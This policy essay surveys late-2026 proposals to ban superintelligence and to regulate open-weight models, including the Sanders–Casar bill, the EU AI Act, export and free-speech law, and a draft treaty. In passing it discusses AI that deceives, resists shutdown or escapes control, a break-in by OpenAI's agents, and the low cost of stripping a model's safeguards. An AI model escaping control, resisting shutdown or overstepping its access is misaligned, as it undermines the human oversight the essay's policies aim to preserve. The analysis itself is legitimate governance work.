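As of December 2026, no major government is known to have banned building or publishing AI above some level of power. But the European Union regulates both, and American officials have restricted particular models without waiting for Congress. Some of the other measures people discuss are only bills, and a few are known only from press reports.

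| Measure | What it concerns | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's rules for general models | Offering and publishing | Law; the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August |
| California's SB 53 | Safety plans and incident reports | Law since January |
| White House restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Offering | Imposed in June; a newer Fable is now on sale |
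| National Security Agency reviews of unreleased models | Offering | Reported; no published rules |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Building, possessing and offering | Introduced in September |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts | Testing and release | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Testing, release and speed of progress | Discussion draft |
| Bans on self-improving AI | Building | Announced by two members of Congress |
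| Ban on Chinese open-weight models | Publishing and use | Reported in July as under consideration |

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the most far-reaching American bill (S. 5493 in the Senate) on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that a system would qualify if it either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

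Besides permanently banning superintelligence, the bill would immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before offering a system to the public.

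Under the condition for ending the pause, a president who disliked the bill could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department empty, or end it quickly by appointing people who wanted weak rules.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued before the full text, proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals, which they compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves the company. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found.

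The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is ten times higher than the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but today's largest training runs are well above it. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips would reach it in a little over a day. The threshold would also become less strict as training methods improve. A run just under it would match today's runs of 10²⁶ operations in about two years if methods improve threefold a year, or in one year if they improve tenfold.

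Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn’t be playing such games". But Cappelletti reports that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants Congress to act on superintelligence, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

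### Would it outlaw models already in use?

The most contested part of the bill concerns systems that are not superintelligent. It would ban any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six listed traits include the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get round restrictions in order to hack into computers
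- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

Del Schlangen objects in the libertarian magazine Reason that models already on sale have these traits. He cites the sponsors' September press release, which described current models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". People could disagree about whether doubling the speed of research "greatly" accelerates it, but the bill also uses the verb "automate", which doesn't depend on how large the speedup is.

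Schlangen is right about the wording. Nearly any chatbot can write a convincing lie if asked, so a court that took "capacity" literally could find that every general model on the market breaks the law. The penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, people are generally reckless if they know of a substantial risk and ignore it. AI developers often can't predict which skills a training run will produce, so a developer who knew this and went ahead might be reckless even if it hoped for a harmless result.

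Sanders and Casar have not published a detailed answer to this objection, but their other statements suggest two. They may expect companies to repair existing models and keep selling them. Casar said when he introduced the bill that it would not pause all AI, and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. In their summary, the new department would also supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", such as hacking without permission or resisting shutdown. Removal could work for a narrow skill, but hacking is hard to separate from ordinary programming. The sponsors could also reply that the bill is meant to outlaw some current models, since they cited those models' abilities as the reason for it.

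Schlangen reports that the ban on precursors would apply to anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys one, and that deploying includes internal use. Counting internal use would close the gap in rules that apply only when a company offers a model to customers. On the ordinary meaning of "possess", it would also apply to anyone who downloads an open-weight model with one of the traits, because they have a copy of it, unless the ban defined the word more narrowly or made an exception.

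In July, Hugging Face's staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. GLM-5.2 can write working attacks on software, so under such a ban a prosecutor could argue that Hugging Face possessed and deployed a banned system, and that it broke the law again by hosting the files for others. People who use a closed model through its developer's service never possess it, so a literal ban on possession would be much harder on users of open models, even when both groups used the models for the same purpose.

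### The difficulty of defining superintelligence in law

The sponsors narrowed their definition within three weeks. Their summary of 3 September covered any AI that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, while the bill they introduced covers only AI that exceeds them. The earlier wording could have applied to a product that had just gone on sale. Axios notes that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the summary, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence.

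Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used a different definition in their 2025 Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Congress Docket, an unofficial guide to bills, summarises the definition as AI that can operate by itself for long periods, outperform people across domains, and potentially modify itself to escape human control.

| Text | What counts as superintelligence | Main difficulty |
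|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's summary, 3 September 2026 | Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so | May cover existing products |
| The bill they introduced, 23 September 2026 | Exceeds people in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Someone has to decide which domains count and which people to compare with |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Combines long-term autonomy, superhuman performance and potential self-modification to escape control | Inspectors may not see the third trait until it is too late |

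Whether a model exceeds "human" performance depends on which humans the law uses for comparison. Leading models already beat the average adult at most written examinations, but beating the best specialist in every field is much harder. A judge could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model depending on the comparison. Counting the domains in which a model beats humans creates a similar problem, because a company could list a thousand trivial tasks that its model fails.

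The summary's phrase "can easily be modified" would matter most for open-weight models. A company can release a model that falls short of the definition, and someone else can then fine-tune it to add the missing capability. Under that wording, the company might have built a banned system, and regulators would have to test models the way Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss, by trying to make them more dangerous.

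President Trump's order renaming AI "super intelligence" has limited effect on these bills, because a law that defines its own terms keeps those definitions whatever federal agencies call the technology. The order is more likely to confuse voters and reporters than judges.

Lawmakers can avoid defining superintelligence by regulating something measurable, usually compute, because developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would apply to systems above 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in S. 5493. But neither threshold would cover DeepSeek-V3, which gained much of R1's reasoning ability through fine-tuning that took little compute. Sanders and Casar's bill uses a compute threshold for its pause but bases its ban on a system's traits. It would therefore cover more of the dangerous systems than a compute threshold alone, but developers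 would find it much harder to tell whether they were complying.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems before release, with a fine of at least $1 million for each day a developer offered an untested one. According to an unofficial copy of the text on Congress.wiki, officials would then use the results to advise Congress on whether controlled systems could become superintelligent, and would draw up options "including potential nationalization". The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent regulatory system. Leaving the definition of superintelligence until after testing would give legislators better evidence for choosing one, as long as nobody builds superintelligence in the meantime.

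### Narrower bans on self-improvement

Casar has since proposed a smaller bill against recursive self-improvement. In a podcast interview released on 11 November, he said this "skinny bill" should be a priority for the next Congress and might win some Republican support. Its ban would last only until people have better control of the situation, unlike the permanent one in S. 5493.

Representative Ro Khanna of California had already announced a similar proposal. His planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for violators (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes the ban as temporary and part of a broader package of rules for the industry.

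These proposals are close to the legal speed limit that Dario Amodei has requested. A narrow bill could therefore attract supporters who would not vote to ban superintelligence. It would also target the process that most worries the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier".

A ban on recursive self-improvement would still need to define the term. According to Schlangen, S. 5493 uses it only once and never defines it, yet Casar pointed to that bill when his interviewer asked how a ban would work. A definition is difficult to write because AI already does a growing share of AI research. A programmer who asks a model to find a bug in training code is using AI to build AI, and so, to a far greater degree, is a laboratory where agents choose the experiments, run them and train the next model without supervision. Legislators could require human approval of each major training run, which inspectors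 could check from company records. But managers might approve whatever the agents recommended, in which case the rule would not slow the research.

### Three bills to regulate frontier models

Other members of Congress want to regulate frontier models without banning a whole class of them. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2026, compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws.

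| Proposal | What is distinctive about it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Tests, with power to block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Approval comes after the model exists |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Evaluators inside companies, developer liability, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

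The SAFE AI draft is the closest of the three to Amodei's proposal because it includes both inspectors inside companies and a possible speed limit. But most of its measures would start too late to prevent the swarm of agents that Amodei fears could appear within 6 to 12 months.

The MONITOR Act could matter more for publishing. If a regulator treats posting weights as a release, a developer would need permission before posting them, which can't be reversed. The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. The developer of a closed model can reduce that liability by monitoring its customers. Developers can't do this once they publish weights, so they might not publish even a fairly safe model unless the law shifted responsibility to whoever modified or ran it.

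Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of frontier models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. It does not stop them from building or publishing any model. An earlier, more ambitious bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Supporters of open models objected that nobody could shut down a published model, and legislators limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill in 2024. He has since become more supportive of oversight, and in September he signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, as Cappelletti reports.

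### What the American government can already stop

The clearest example of government power over a model came in June 2026, when the White House restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic found the restriction so hard to apply that it withdrew both models from everyone. An online service usually knows a customer's email address and payment card, which are poor evidence of nationality.

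Officials restricted access to Anthropic's Fable without a new law on frontier AI, so the government can clearly stop the sale of a leading model quickly when the model is closed and its developer is American. But Anthropic still had the weights, and Fable has since returned to the market in a stronger version. Preventing all companies from training the next model is much harder than stopping the sale of one.

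The National Security Agency's reported reviews go further because they take place before a model is released. Critics describe the system as licensing, but the government has not published the rules. A company therefore can't tell in advance what it has to prove, and outsiders can't tell whether officials rejected a model because it was dangerous or because of a grudge against its maker. Trump has described his public policy as not putting on the brakes. If the reports are accurate, his administration is privately practising something close to licensing despite opposing it in public.

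These powers depend on there being a company that officials can contact. In May 2013, the American group Defense Distributed posted plans for a plastic gun that people could make with a 3D printer. The State Department quickly ordered the group to take the plans down, and it did. But people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days, and the plans stayed public because copies soon appeared on other sites.

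### Export law and published weights

Export controls are the usual American tool for keeping dangerous technology from rivals. They are poorly suited to open models because they generally exempt technology and software already published without restrictions on who may have it. The exemption makes sense for scientific papers, since requiring a licence to send a paper abroad is pointless if anyone there can read it online. But it also means that a developer might need a licence to send weights privately to one foreign company, yet would not need one to post the same weights for the entire world.

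In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department tried to control weights directly. For most countries, its rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted models with public weights, because officials thought their benefits then outweighed their risks. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since foreigners could download the open one instead.

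That second exemption was sensible, but it meant that every strong open release would have exempted more closed models from the controls. A Chinese developer could have weakened American export controls by publishing a good model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, just before companies had to comply with it.

The government could require developers to get a licence before first publishing a model's weights. This requirement would apply while developers could still choose not to publish, but an American court would have to decide whether it regulated a technology or censored speech.

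### Are weights protected speech?

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when American law treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he needed an export licence, and he sued. In 1999, an appeals court panel ruled two to one in his favour. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the rules gave officials too much freedom to forbid publication without prompt court review.

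Bernstein's victory is less useful to AI developers than people often assume. The court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could hear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they heard it. In 2000, a different appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that the government could still regulate code for what it does if it had a good enough reason.

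Other cases went against the publishers. The State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a book with encryption code printed in it but not a disk with the same code, and a judge upheld that distinction in 1996. In 2001, an appeals court upheld an order that stopped the hacker magazine *2600* from posting a program that unlocked copy-protected films. The judges accepted that the program was speech but thought the law could restrict its function, which was to unlock a film at the click of a mouse. The government had also persuaded a judge in 1979 to block *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb, although the article was plainly speech.

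Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is. Bernstein wrote his program line by line and other mathematicians could read it, whereas nobody writes a model's weights or can read them for the ideas they express. People download weights mainly to run them, which makes them more like the program that unlocked films. But researchers also study weights and share them to communicate results, and the model's entire purpose is to produce language. No appeals court is known to have settled the question.

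A court that treated weights as partly speech and partly machine would probably ask whether a rule against publishing them served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. A law that blocked only models that had failed a published danger test would have a fair chance of surviving. A ban on all open weights above some size would be less likely to survive, because it would also block many harmless models. The reported NSA reviews would be especially vulnerable if officials extended them to publication, since unpublished criteria give officials the sort of freedom that troubled the judges in Bernstein's case.

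### Barring Chinese models

In July 2026, American officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, though the plan is known only from press reports. Hawley had already proposed a bill in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, that would have forbidden importing AI technology from China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Critics pointed out that a student who downloaded R1 might count as importing it. The bill did not become law.

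The law that lets presidents block foreign transactions in an emergency has contained an exception for "informational materials" since 1988. Judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they stopped Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. If a president used the law to block Chinese models without Congress, a company that hosts them could argue that weights are informational materials too. Congress has more freedom, since the Supreme Court ruled in January 2025 that the law Congress passed against TikTok could stand despite free-speech objections.

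The Commerce Department has also barred foreign software on security grounds. In 2024, it stopped the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus programs to Americans or updating the ones they had. It didn't punish people who kept using the programs, and didn't need to, because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. A downloaded AI model, however, keeps working just as well without them. Officials could stop American companies from hosting or selling Chinese models, which would deter most businesses from using them, but they would have to search people's computers to do much more.

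### What the European Union requires of open models

The EU's AI Act is the most important law now in force on publishing general-purpose models. It permits open weights and lets fully open developers skip some technical paperwork, though they must still publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. The European Commission interprets "open" strictly and excludes licences that forbid commercial use or bar companies with very many users, so Meta's Llama licence would fail.

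The relief ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not it publishes the weights. After publication, protecting the weights against theft makes little sense because anyone can download them, and the developer may never hear about incidents on other people's computers.

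The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but nobody can recall every copy of a published one. Regulators therefore have much more power over an open model before its release than afterwards.

People who modify a published model are mostly exempt from these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, they count as developers only if they use more than about a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 costs about $1,200, which buys at most 2 × 10²¹ operations at $2 an hour per chip, less than a thousandth of the threshold. The exemption is sensible for a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its scans, but it also covers someone who makes a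 model much more dangerous.

### Tiered release and safe harbours

A rule could allow levels of access between a closed model and a public one. The think tank CFG wants a tiered system in which a developer could open a model further only after showing that each step was safe. The developer might begin with a monitored service, then let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's machines, then lend the weights to approved researchers, and finally publish them.

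The early steps are reversible. Lending the weights is much riskier because they can leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did. Regulators who approve lending should probably assume the weights will become public, and hold that step to the same standard as full publication. Researchers could instead work with the weights on the developer's computers, though some would object to depending on the company they were investigating.

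A safe harbour would reward developers for following such a procedure. Dean Ball proposed a version in 2025 in which companies could choose to meet the standards of government-licensed private regulators and receive protection from certain lawsuits in return. A similar rule for publishing could protect developers from liability for what others later did with a model, provided it had withstood independent fine-tuning attacks. Small developers might welcome this most, because a single lawsuit could ruin them. But people harmed by misuse of the model could then sue only the attacker, whom they may never identify, so the safe harbour would be fair only if the tests were demanding and kept up to date.

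### Might China close its weights?

American and European rules on publishing would matter less if Chinese developers kept releasing the best open models. Chinese law has so far concentrated on AI services offered to the public. Rules in force since August 2023 require companies to register and assess any such service in China, but exempt developers who don't provide one. The government has also encouraged open-source AI, which helps Chinese companies win users abroad despite having fewer advanced chips.

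There are some signs that companies are becoming less willing to publish their models. In September 2025, Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, private but continued to publish smaller models. In August 2026, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks to work on its safeguards. Alibaba's decision looks commercial and Z.ai's looks cautious, and neither required a government order. A company that has spent heavily on training may prefer to charge for its best model once it no longer needs free downloads to attract attention.

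Beijing could also intervene directly by adding model weights to its list of technologies that companies need permission to export. It added recommendation algorithms in 2020, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. Qing Yuan's essay in *Qiushi* gives reasons on both sides, warning that frontier models may escape control but also defending developing countries' right to share in AI. Many of those countries get AI mainly through free Chinese models, so closing those models would reduce Beijing's influence as well as the risk.

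## Does open publication make a ban impossible, or more urgent?

Even if Chinese developers stopped publishing their models tomorrow, people would keep the ones they had already downloaded. Each strong release therefore raises the minimum level of AI that anyone with enough chips will have, regardless of later laws.

### What a ban could do about published models

In their November 2025 draft treaty, Scher and colleagues write that it isn't feasible to stop people from using models whose weights are already public, so they try to limit how much people can improve them. The draft caps further training of older models at 10²³ operations. Developers trained gpt-oss-120b with about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could legally add more than about 2% to that in one run.

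The cap would stop a company from turning an old model into a new frontier model through massive additional training, but it would do less to prevent small improvements. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored building, would reach the cap in about ten weeks. Their owner would need approval for any run above 10²² operations, but inspectors might never learn of the run. The draft also doesn't say whether several small runs on the same model count as one. A person could train a published model for a few days and post the result, and someone on another continent could continue from there. Özcan and colleagues found thousands of modified models already in circulation, so people are used to building on one another's versions.

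People could also use a published model to train a successor by distillation. The draft deals with this fairly well for larger runs. Developers would have to show inspectors all their training code and data and use only methods on an approved list, which could exclude distillation. Runs below 10²² operations would escape these checks, but a model trained from scratch with so little computation would probably be weak.

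The draft offers no good way to deal with a published model that is already dangerous. Its limits work only if development stops before anyone trains such a model. Publication makes that deadline stricter, because once a model is out, inspectors would have to find every copy.

The longer a ban is delayed, therefore, the stronger the models the public will already have when it starts. Suppose negotiators need two years to agree on a ban, and open models stay about six months behind closed ones. On the day the ban starts, the public will have models about as strong as the best closed ones 18 months from now. A supporter of a ban can reasonably treat this as a reason to hurry. The ban would be pointless only if those public models could already cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

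### Weights and methods

Publishing a model's weights lets other people use it, while publishing the methods behind it lets other people with chips build the next one. Many releases include both. DeepSeek, for example, published detailed papers along with the weights of its V3 and R1 models.

Google researchers published the transformer, a network design, in 2017. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of ordinary progress. Another method that saved as much computation would let sixteen H100s do in a little over three months what would otherwise take them two years.

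Published weights save even more work, but only the work of training that one model. The same sixteen chips would need about ten years to train gpt-oss-120b, which their owner can download in an afternoon. The owner still can't train a stronger model than before, except by modifying gpt-oss-120b or training another model on its answers.

For a ban meant to last decades, published methods are therefore a greater threat than published weights, because each new method lowers the number of chips that a secret project needs. Scher and colleagues seem to agree. Their draft would forbid countries to let anyone publish, teach or fund prohibited research, but none of its fifteen articles deals directly with publishing weights. They discuss weights mainly in a list of steps that governments could take now, including a proposal for the United States to work with China on standards for open models that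 might help people make biological weapons.

The draft's precedent for secrecy is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under that law, information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. A similar rule for AI could keep new methods secret, and Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to obey the law. But thousands of people already know the current methods, many of which are in public papers.

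The difference between weights and methods would largely disappear if a published model could do AI research well, because anyone who downloaded it could use it to invent new methods.

### Bostrom's argument about openness

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) was the first thorough analysis of how openness might affect the risk from superintelligence. It appeared when the leading laboratories still published much of their research. Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas promptly, not publishing model weights.

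He thought openness would probably speed up progress somewhat, because researchers would stop duplicating one another's work. A law that forced companies to be open might slow it instead, since companies invest less in ideas they can't profit from. In either case, he expected the effect on speed to matter less than the effect on competition.

If every developer has the same algorithms, the leader's advantage shrinks. Bostrom imagined a developer that has finished an advanced AI but needs six more months to design and test a way to control it. A developer with a long lead can take that time, but one with rivals close behind will lose its lead if it waits. The more rivals there are, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without controls. The same pressure would discourage any safety measure that made the AI slower, such as one that made it run a hundred times slower than an unsafe AI,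 an example Bostrom gave.

Openness also has advantages in his account. It makes one small group less likely to seize all the benefits of superintelligence. Outsiders can look for dangers that a laboratory's staff have convinced themselves don't exist. And if developers expect to share the benefits even when somebody else finishes first, they have less reason to put speed ahead of safety.

Bostrom doubted that many competing AIs would keep one another in check, as some people hope they would, partly because developers who share code may build AIs with the same flaw. He tentatively concluded that the tighter race was an important disadvantage of openness for anyone trying to reduce the risk of extinction, but that laboratories should be open about their safety methods and goals. Krakovna (2016), responding to an early version of the paper in *Clopen AI*, had also asked which parts of AI research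 to open and which to close.

Bostrom also considered a compromise in which a developer publishes freely at first and stops when its work becomes dangerous. But a developer who can stop publishing at any time hasn't really promised to share anything. OpenAI, for example, launched with a promise to share its research but now keeps its best models closed.

### Has openness tightened the race?

By 2026, the race looked much as Bostrom had feared. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of open weights is narrowing its gap with the United States. The best open models trail the best closed ones by months, about as long as the leader in Bostrom's example needed for its safety work. A leading company that paused to do that work would lose almost all of its lead over the open models, and its closed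 rivals are even closer behind.

But publication is only one cause. Anthropic attributes much of China's progress to distillation from American models, which works on closed models too. The leading American companies have become more secretive about their methods since 2017, but they are still close together. Keeping weights private evidently doesn't give a company a big enough lead to slow down safely.

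Bostrom predicted that when everyone had the same algorithms, access to chips would decide who led. That now holds for training the next model, but not for using a recent one.

Ball's claim that free models will destroy the investment needed to reach the frontier is still in dispute. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that free models are little threat if customers still pay for the best ones, and that if customers won't pay, the best models weren't worth the price. Developers have kept training larger models while free ones spread, so any loss of incentive has not been large enough to stop them.

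In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) wants to use that loss of incentive deliberately. On the day Amodei called for companies to pace themselves, Gold proposed a law requiring them to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. He thinks this would slow development. The law would probably reduce what a company earns from each model. But Gold would exempt internal models, so a company could keep its strongest system private and use it for research. Anyone could also download the models it did sell and use their hacking skills.

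### Four combinations

A government can allow or ban the development of stronger models, and it can allow or restrict publication. Each combination has a different main danger.

| Stronger models | Publication | Main danger | Who holds the most power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Free | Misuse by anyone, and a closer race | Companies that can train the next model, though everyone can use recent ones |
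| Allowed | Restricted | A few organisations abuse their AI or lose control of it | Those companies and the governments over them |
| Banned | Free | Misuse and gradual improvement of existing models | Nobody has a large lead, but people with more chips can do more |
| Banned | Restricted | Secret projects, and abuse of the power to enforce | The enforcing governments, and companies that hold the best closed models |

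Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known defender of keeping powerful AI legal and freely available. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes his view that closed systems controlling everyone's "digital diet" are more dangerous than any imagined misuse of open ones. Lambert (2026) argues in *6 months to live for open models* that if the United States alone banned a model, criminals could still download it from abroad while law-abiding Americans went without. He thinks only a global agreement could limit open models and that the world isn't close to one. Hedlin also wants open models to continue, but wants the United States to make safer ones a national priority so that people don't depend on China's.

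**Allowed and restricted.** This category includes CFG's tiered system and licensed access to powerful models. Anthropic's proposal for safety tests before release is close to it. A developer whose model failed the tests could presumably keep developing it.

The main objection is that this leaves a few companies or states in sole control. Scher and colleagues estimate that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control it. Lambert makes a more immediate complaint, that restrictions limit the benefits of cheap AI to a few companies. He also doubts that closed models are as secure as their makers suggest, since outsiders got into Anthropic's Mythos during a small private trial. Anthropic itself warns that the most dangerous model may be one a government trains in secret for its army and police, and a rule against publishing would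 not affect that model.

OpenAI's leaders have suggested limiting AI development without banning it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want laboratories to agree on how capable superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Such an agreement would bind only the laboratories that signed it, not somebody who downloaded a published model and trained it further, so the limit for open models would have to be lower.

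*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) makes a reasonable case that a government should stop frontier development and leave open models alone. danielms, who discloses working for a company that serves open models, argues that current open models can't improve themselves and that smaller laboratories lack the computing power to use them for that purpose. Frontier companies' internal models, by this account, are far ahead and probably pulling away.

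The argument holds for today's open models but needs at least one exception. If a ban left publication unrestricted, a company that could no longer build anything better might publish its strongest internal model, even if that model had prompted the ban and the company's own staff considered it unsafe to release.

Governments could both ban powerful AI and restrict its publication. Sanders and Casar's bill comes closest to this, because it would forbid building or possessing a system with dangerous traits. Scher and colleagues would restrict development and the publication of methods, but mostly tolerate the weights already in circulation. Combining a ban with publication limits closes the most gaps, but it also gives governments the most power. A company that already had the best closed model could keep selling it without competition from a better one or a free copy.

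### Misuse or loss of control?

People often choose different combinations of policies on building and publishing AI because they fear different harms. If the danger is a person using AI to attack others, it grows with the number of people who can use a capable model without supervision. Restricting publication then helps a lot, because a company can monitor its customers and block the worst requests. Someone who fears only misuse, and trusts the companies, has little reason to stop them from building better models.

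If the danger is that people lose control of AI, that danger begins in the laboratory, before anyone decides whether to publish. Piper (2026) points out in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to hand most of their research to AI within about two years, with people eventually doing little more than reading the results. Keeping the weights secret doesn't make that plan safer. Someone who fears loss of control therefore needs limits on building AI, and a rule against publishing can't replace them.

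Publication still matters to that person once a published model can escape control. Suppose three companies run such a model, each with a 0.1% chance per year of letting it escape. The chance of at least one escape in a year is about 0.3%. If a thousand groups run published copies equally carefully, the chance is about 63%. These figures are invented, and treating the groups' mistakes as independent exaggerates the difference, because copies of one model share its flaws. But many of the thousand groups would be less careful than a large company, and some might remove the controls on purpose.

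The value of open research also depends on which harm is the concern. If outside researchers study published weights and find a way to keep AI under control, every laboratory can use that method. They can do much less about misuse, because criminals can keep running the old version.

People who fear concentrated power can support free publication or a ban that stops anyone from getting far ahead, but they should be most suspicious of letting companies build powerful AI in private. That policy best suits someone worried only about misuse. LeCun and the supporters of a ban disagree about almost everything, but both have reason to reject it.
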